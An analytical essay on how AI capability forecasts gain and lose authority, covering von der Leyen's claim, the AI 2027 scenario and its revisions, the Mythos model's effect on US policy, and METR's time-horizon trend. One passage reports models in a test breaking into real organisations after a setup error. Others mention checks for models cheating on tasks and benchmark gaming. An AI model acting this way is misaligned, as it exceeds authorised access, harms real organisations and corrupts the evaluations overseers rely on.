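"We expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast by any ordinary reading, so the spokesperson was renaming a forecast after someone challenged it, as Briggs accused climate modellers of doing. But the argument for a flexible budget had only ever needed the weaker claim, so the Commission could have withdrawn the date and kept the argument.

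Shrishak and Birhane think the damage went beyond one speech. They quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI, a disputed term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. They also object to a €7 million project to give Commission staff their own generative AI. The plan came out in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech cannot have produced it. The two documents suggest that officials in Brussels already shared this expectation. Whether an office chatbot is worth €7 million need not depend on whether AI is about to reason like a person.

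### What developers know and what they sell

The letter's best argument is about incentives. A company that has to raise enormous sums gains if investors and governments believe its product will soon match human beings. Its chief executive would have reason to say so whether or not it was true, so the statement is weak evidence. The letter's objection that such claims lacked "formal proof" went too far, because no forecast of a new technology could have that. The letter also did not establish what a disinterested expert would have said.

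Discarding what AI developers say would mean losing information that outsiders do not have. Developers see models months before anyone else and know how much they plan to spend on the next ones. In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, Ruschemeier (2026) severely criticizes the industry's influence in Brussels, but she grants that the companies have "a significant knowledge advantage" because only a handful of them can afford to build the largest models. She thinks this advantage makes their influence more of a problem, because universities struggle to compete and regulators end up learning about AI from the firms they are supposed to regulate.

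The Commission's behaviour supports her description. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in late May 2026 Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to learn what Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could do and to ask for access to it. Six months after the letter, they were going back to one of the three companies it had warned them about, because nobody else had the model.

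Still, officials with access to a model can check what its developer says it can do, but they have to rely on the speaker's judgement about when AI will equal people. Chief executives are badly placed to give a cautious answer. They depend on the research and are committed to it, but they mostly don't run the experiments, and MacKenzie would expect people in that position to have the fewest doubts. Huang is a step further from the research, because he sells the chips.

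A forecast from an interested party can at least be specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic had told the White House science office to expect powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubts this, but lists abilities that would settle the question, including automating AI research almost completely and doing the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do anything on the list at the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong, whereas von der Leyen's sentence came with no list to check it against.

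### Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026

"Approach" doesn't specify how close, and "human reasoning" could mean solving a hard problem in one field or handling everything a competent adult deals with in a week. The evidence from 2026 looks very different depending on which meaning is used.

She has a good deal of support on the narrow meaning, since AI models can now do work that security professionals would call reasoning. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. American officials considered Mythos a danger to national security because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. That summer OpenAI warned that its advanced models could "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems", according to a review of AI policy news by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

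The same review also describes a test in which some of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations. The models had been told they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them live internet access. Anthropic said they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The break-ins were a serious failure of control, but they provide little evidence of how well the models reason.

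Mathematicians objected most sharply to the broad meaning. In the Leiden Declaration of 2026, they warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of claims about machine intelligence, quotes their complaint that companies use particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. A model that proves theorems may still be unreliable at work that can't be defined as precisely.

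The declaration had more than 2,300 signatories by June, according to Leiden University (2026). The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, a prominent supporter, said that automated proofs and "machine-generated reasoning" were already transforming mathematics, so doubt about the machines' abilities was evidently not his reason for signing.

These events show that AI approached human reasoning in some demanding fields in 2026, but not that it did so in general. Von der Leyen's supporters can point to the progress in those fields and the letter's signatories to the lack of evidence beyond them, so neither side has to admit a mistake. The forecast was too vague for later events to change its authority much, so most of the argument was about where it came from.

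### The most likely year and the median year

*AI 2027* was far more specific. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In a 2021 blog post he described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which he had expected in 2025 but which happened in 2022, and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was not neutral, because he had helped write *AI 2027*. But a record in forecasting AI is a much better reason to trust an AI forecast than Song Jian's record in missile guidance was to trust his population targets.

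*AI 2027* tells its story almost month by month. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland accepts that every added detail is another chance to be wrong. The team took that risk to give people specific claims to examine. When they began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning he gave it an even chance of arriving by then. His median had moved later by the time they published, but Lifland says the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

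Those two statements are compatible. Here are the probabilities that an imaginary forecaster might give for the arrival of AGI:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| After 2030, or never | 40% | |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking that AGI will probably come later. The median is later than the mode because AGI might take decades longer than expected but cannot arrive before now.

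Choosing the likeliest year for a story is defensible if readers know that this is what the year means. Writing the story one period at a time raises a further problem, which a critic pointed out online. Say that a project has ten steps, each of which takes one month with a probability of 60 per cent and three months with a probability of 40 per cent. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome at every step will finish the project in ten months. The chance of that is

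0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

The most likely total is 18 months, because in a typical run four of the ten steps are slow. A scenario built from the most probable event at each step can therefore take much less time than the most likely total.

*AI 2027* still reached the White House. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Later that month, Vance told Douthat that he worried about "this stuff" and had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. SE Gyges, in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, took this as proof that the scenario had failed, since it had left its most powerful reader thinking about the arms race. The scenario had apparently persuaded Vance to take the subject seriously, though he already had his own ideas about what to do.

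### A revision that looked like a retraction

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that when the scenario came out, the team already expected AGI later than 2027, and that its timelines were now "a bit longer still". An OpenAI employee replied "bro what", and Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included both the episode and the reply.

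The forecasts had not changed suddenly. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, lists the median dates he and Lifland had given for AGI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
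| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, counting "2028" as the middle of that year. Starting from the year in the title gives about three and a half years, because that compares an old mode with a new median. Lifland's July revision came partly from corrections to the team's model, so events were not the only reason for the later date.

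The change looks even smaller against the longer record. The team reconstructs Kokotajlo's median forecast in 2018 as about 2070, based on a remark that gave a 30 per cent chance by 2040. Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060, and in 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests. Two people are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but their history fits the Commission's claim that AI was moving faster than older forecasts had suggested.

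Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had called the scenario fiction from the start, treated the November post as a surrender. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled, though this is Marcus's account and it suited his argument. Transformer also cited Krishnan when it observed that talk of imminent AGI had gone out of fashion.

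Marcus said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so this was just about true, but he still saw a nearly even chance of AGI by then, whereas Marcus thinks the idea was never sound. Marcus also claimed that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around the fantasy. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and in February Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. *AI 2027* was not published until April, so it cannot have been the source of that policy. Officials may have been expecting rapid progress for other reasons, and Marcus thinks they got the idea from podcasts.

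Newspapers did not report the longer timeline until January 2026, after Kokotajlo's team released a new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back" his timeline and that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. It also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected it to take longer.

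AI Futures Project complained that several papers with similar stories had compared the old mode, or most likely date, with a different kind of figure. The papers had used the date on the model's website, which was calculated by setting every input to its median and so was not necessarily the median date. If AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of arriving by 2030, setting both to their medians gives 2030, but the chance of having both by then is only one in four. The website also used Lifland's inputs by default, so readers saw his longer timeline attributed to Kokotajlo.

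The team admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. That matters more than the reporters' mistakes, because these forecasters, like Rasmussen's reactor team, had qualified their estimate in the text but presented it in a way that encouraged people to forget the qualifications. Hardly anybody who hears the title *AI 2027* would guess that its lead author thought 2028 more likely. Krishnan had some reason to feel misled, even though the statement that supposedly exposed the mistake mostly repeated what the forecasters already believed.

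Forecasters should change their dates as they learn more, and those who never did would deserve less trust. A stronger reason for concern is that Kokotajlo's median had moved later at every step in the table. If he could have predicted the direction of his next revision, he should have made it already. The run ended in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the dates earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

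Von der Leyen's claim had lost authority differently. Her critics attacked its source, which is a good way to reduce confidence in a claim but does not show whether it is true. Kokotajlo's critics quoted his own finding that eight months of progress had been slower than in the story. That was evidence against his forecast, but they made too much of it. The Commission stood by its statement while quietly weakening it. Kokotajlo's team openly changed its numbers, which may well have done more damage among people who read only the headlines.

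### Mythos and the Trump administration

When Krishnan was reading about Kokotajlo's longer timelines, the administration still regarded fears about AI as exaggerated. David Sacks, who led its AI policy, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025 the Commerce Department had dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

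Within weeks of the Mythos announcement in April 2026, officials were discussing a formal government review of powerful models before their release, a policy close to the Biden one that Trump had revoked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute early access to their models. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the administration's change of position to Mythos, and many officials would probably agree.

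In June the US government went further and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds. Anthropic then disabled access to them, according to Inshorts' *EU Commission reviews impact of US order curbing Anthropic access*. Euronews (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Faegre Drinker notes that Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent agency to vet AI models.

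The order of events suggests that the demonstration influenced the policy more than the forecasts did. Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, but nearly a year passed without any visible softening of the policy. The change came within weeks of Mythos. A forecast needs authority because people cannot check it yet. Officials had less need to trust anyone about Mythos, because the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products and the government could see what it found.

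Other things had changed besides Mythos. Leo Schwartz of The Information, a technology news site, attributes the collapse of the administration's anti-regulation policy to staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views. Sacks had left his post as AI czar, and Platformer adds that public anger about data centres was setting the White House against its own voters. A new adviser with different opinions might have changed the policy without Mythos, but staff changes alone seem less likely to have produced a dispute about which 70 companies could use one particular model.

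The forecasts may still have mattered in the slower way that Weiss described, by giving officials some idea of what Mythos might lead to. Mythos's hacking ability was a reason to restrict that model. To justify reviewing every powerful model before release, officials also had to believe that later models would be at least as dangerous, and no demonstration of an existing model could prove that. They needed people to trust the reviewers too. A better forecast would not have reassured critics of the plan, who feared that the administration would use its power to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

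## A measured trend in AI capability in official reports

Ursula von der Leyen and Daniel Kokotajlo relied heavily on judgement when they gave dates for human-level AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American research organisation, publishes a trend in what AI models have already done, which officials can cite more comfortably. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), published by the White House on 21 January 2026, stated that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every 7 months for six years. Eight days later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Both figures can be right, but extending them to the end of 2027 gives very different forecasts.

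### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2). Researchers estimate the length of tasks that nobody has finished under timed conditions.

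Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses h and β to fit that model's results. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 per cent for a four-hour task and 20 per cent for a sixteen-hour task.

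Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The person is assumed to be new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and would need longer than a colleague who already knew the code. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being even on each one. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

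On 22 January, the day after the Council's report appeared, one of the measure's main developers set out further limits in a note published by METR (2026). He thought many people overstated the precision of the estimates. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. He also warned that people cannot necessarily hand over tasks as long as a model's 50 per cent horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

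### Seven months and 89 days

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and measured 14 models again. METR published the doubling times from both sets.

| Models included | Old set of tasks | New set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column because progress has sped up, and an average over six years includes the slower early period. In the new results, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every 5.7 months between the first two models and about every 3.7 months between the last two. Over the whole period, it doubled about every 5 months.

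Some of the difference comes from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. With the new set, its estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the fall from 109 to 89 days is not evidence of faster progress. The full-series figure did not change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

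The Council of Economic Advisers took its 7-month figure from a post METR published in March 2025. This was reasonable because a few new models or tasks would change a six-year trend less than a shorter one. But METR's original report also said that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the faster estimate rested on only six data points.

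The Council left that possibility out, although it would have strengthened the argument that the speed of change "cannot be overstated". Officials' obvious motive to drop caveats that weaken their case therefore doesn't explain the omission. The Council may simply have copied the best-known number.

Other omissions did make the result sound stronger. The title of the Council's chart mentions software engineering and the 50 per cent success rate, but the paragraph about the trend mentions neither. It concludes that AI is becoming better at managing larger projects "on its own", which METR's tasks do not measure, but it also warns that the best AI agents cannot yet carry out substantial projects by themselves.

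METR's measure also had considerable authority before the Council cited it. By January 2026 it had attracted attention and criticism for nine months, so it is hard to credit the White House with much of the measure's later influence.

### Two years at three speeds

If a horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after T months it will be

H × 2^(T/d)

The table shows how time horizons would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) if they kept doubling at a constant rate. The doubling time in the middle row is close to METR's figure of 131 days for models since 2023. A working month is 167 hours, the figure METR uses.

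| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Equivalent working time | Date when the horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 57 hours | A week and a half | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 340 hours | Two months | July 2027 |
| 89 days | 1,600 hours | Nine months | February 2027 |

A government that began drafting rules for month-long AI projects at the start of 2026 and took two years would finish in good time if the first row was right, and almost a year late if the last row was right. It might also choose different policies, because officials who expect the first row can wait to see how employers use the models, while those who expect the last have to decide with the evidence they already have.

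The starting point is also uncertain, but this matters less than the uncertainty in the doubling time. METR gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon, so the upper bound is about four times the lower. After two years, the fastest doubling time in the table gives a horizon 27 times as long as the slowest does.

The same comparison shows the size of METR's correction of 3 March 2026. METR's software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which flattened every curve slightly. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task, so fixing the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, and it delays every date in the last column by about a month at the fastest rate and a little over two months at the slowest. The trend itself would also be slightly slower, because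 the mistake had affected older models less.

### How far the trend can be trusted

Other choices affect the estimates more than the mistake did. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and without them the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of AI research tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects the gap simply shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

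METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which moved its 50 per cent point towards longer tasks. This can happen because the horizon is estimated from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, rather than observed directly from what a model can do.

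Outside critics have focused on the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 scored. The topics of the tasks are public, so an AI company could improve its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* accepts that there is a trend over several years but argues that the estimates are too noisy to show a trend over shorter periods. If so, the 89-day figure deserves much less confidence than the 7-month one, even though it is more recent.

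Nobody knows whether the faster pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. AI companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing it at that rate once it takes up a large share of their computing. According to the January note for METR, however, there is a good argument that growth will eventually speed up, since an AI that could do everything people do would have an unlimited time horizon. The *AI 2027* team's forecasting model includes a number for this effect, and changing that number alone can move the predicted date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

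METR's present tasks will not settle the matter. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Every horizon in the table for November 2027 is far above that. METR could therefore no longer reliably measure how far ahead a model like Mythos was, at a time when Mythos was changing the Trump administration's policy.

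Timing people on longer tasks would be expensive. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. To time three people on each of ten month-long tasks, it would have to pay for 30 months of skilled work, and some of those people would probably fail. It would also have to decide what counts as a month-long task, because most human projects of that length involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. The January note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" partly for this reason.

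### The Council's range for economic growth

The Council of Economic Advisers was more careful to show disagreement about AI's economic effects than about the trend in AI capability. It listed nine studies and concluded that AI could raise GDP by anything from 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Daron Acemoglu's estimate for the United States, 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, is at the bottom of that range.

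The figure at the top of the range, 45 per cent, is an annual growth rate, while the others are increases in the level of GDP. It comes from a 2001 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson calculated how fast the economy would grow if machines could do every human task. Ten years of growth at that rate would make an economy 41 times as large (1.45¹⁰), whereas a 45 per cent increase in the level of GDP would make it 1.45 times as large. A note under the Council's table explains that Hanson's figure is a growth rate, but the sentence that readers are most likely to quote combines the two kinds of figure.

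The Council had also set aside Hanson's case, writing that AGI was "generally outside the scope" of its analysis, which dealt with AI that can do some human tasks but not all. This was a fair choice for economists who wanted to work from data. Without Hanson's figure, the range would have ended at 45 per cent, the upper estimate of a 2024 paper for the Bank for International Settlements.

The exclusion is harder to defend because the Council used the trend in task length to show how rapidly AI was improving. Its growth estimates mostly came from studies published before the improvement of 2025, and it did not say what would happen to the economy if the trend continued.

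AI investment had added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and the Council also thought this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates in the range. But building data centres adds to GDP while the work lasts, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive.

### What the forecasts lack

In April 2026 RAND published a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It found that AI forecasters lacked four things: past AGI forecasts that have proved right or wrong, tests that stay difficult, current knowledge of what companies' internal models can do, and independent checks of influential forecasting models.

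The first gap is unavoidable for now, because nobody can have a record of predicting AGI correctly before it exists. An earlier study of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The second gap affects far more than METR. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on a 57-subject knowledge test that its designers intended to stay hard for years. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, close to human experts, and the test soon stopped distinguishing between the best models.

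Independent checks matter because AI companies are sometimes involved in the tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score.

Sarma and colleagues also rated the evidence that officials commonly cite. They had the most confidence in the growth of computing power, the scale of investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They had the least confidence in specific dates for AGI and in forecasts of economic impact, which were the Council's main subject. Their high rating for the movement of forecasts is debatable. Surveys, betting markets and models have all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them read one another's work and react to the same new products. Sarma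 and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters can make the same errors because they move in the same social circles.

Forecasters can also affect what they measure. Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a computer chip became a plan for the chip industry, and he later called such a trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI companies could likewise treat METR's trend line as the pace they have to match to keep up with their rivals.

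An unusual weakness of the review is that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text, and the researchers had to correct false citations and overstated claims. Readers may reasonably question a review of AI's prospects that AI companies' products helped to write, but the researchers disclosed this at the start and described how they had checked the text.

The review describes the trend in task length more clearly than the Council, which could have been as clear with one more sentence. According to the review, AI agents could complete week-long pieces of work by the late 2020s if the long-run trend continues, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continues.

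### Measuring in-house and agreeing a text

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models itself. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and found that progress on its own cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. It used a stricter success rate than the Council and asked only about cyber capability.

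A government that employs people to run such tests has staff who can answer hostile questions about the method. The European Commission had nobody who could do this when campaigners asked about von der Leyen's date, because the date came from company executives. But in-house expertise does not guarantee careful presentation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could consult the team that produced the 1975 reactor study and still overstated its findings.

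The British measurements are also not fully independent of METR's, because in January 2026 METR moved its tests to Inspect, software that the institute had developed. When METR ran its old tasks on both systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on the old software and 164 on Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These differences are well within METR's margins of error. Sharing software makes it easier for each organisation to repeat the other's work, but a fault in it could skew both sets of results.

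METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, which takes about 1,000 runs and people to check whether the model cheated. It does not manage to test every important release, and a government institute would face the same problem if companies released several models in a month.

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, relies on agreement among many experts. Its 2026 edition gives a wide range for progress to 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration. Governments that disagree about AI can all accept such a range, which helps the report's legitimacy. But almost any outcome in 2030 will fit it, so the outcome will reveal little about the quality of the experts' judgement. The range is also little help to a minister setting a training budget for 2027.

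Reaching agreement is also slow. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report that it needed two updates that autumn because AI was improving too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The updates were a sensible fix, but each one gives experts less time to argue over the wording, and much of the report's authority comes from that process.

RAND's researchers suggest that officials avoid depending on a single date. Officials could agree in advance what they will do when AI reaches a particular ability, such as completing software projects that take several weeks, and then watch for it. They would then not have to choose between 7 months and 89 days. They would still need a way to tell when a model had reached that point, and none of METR's current tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.
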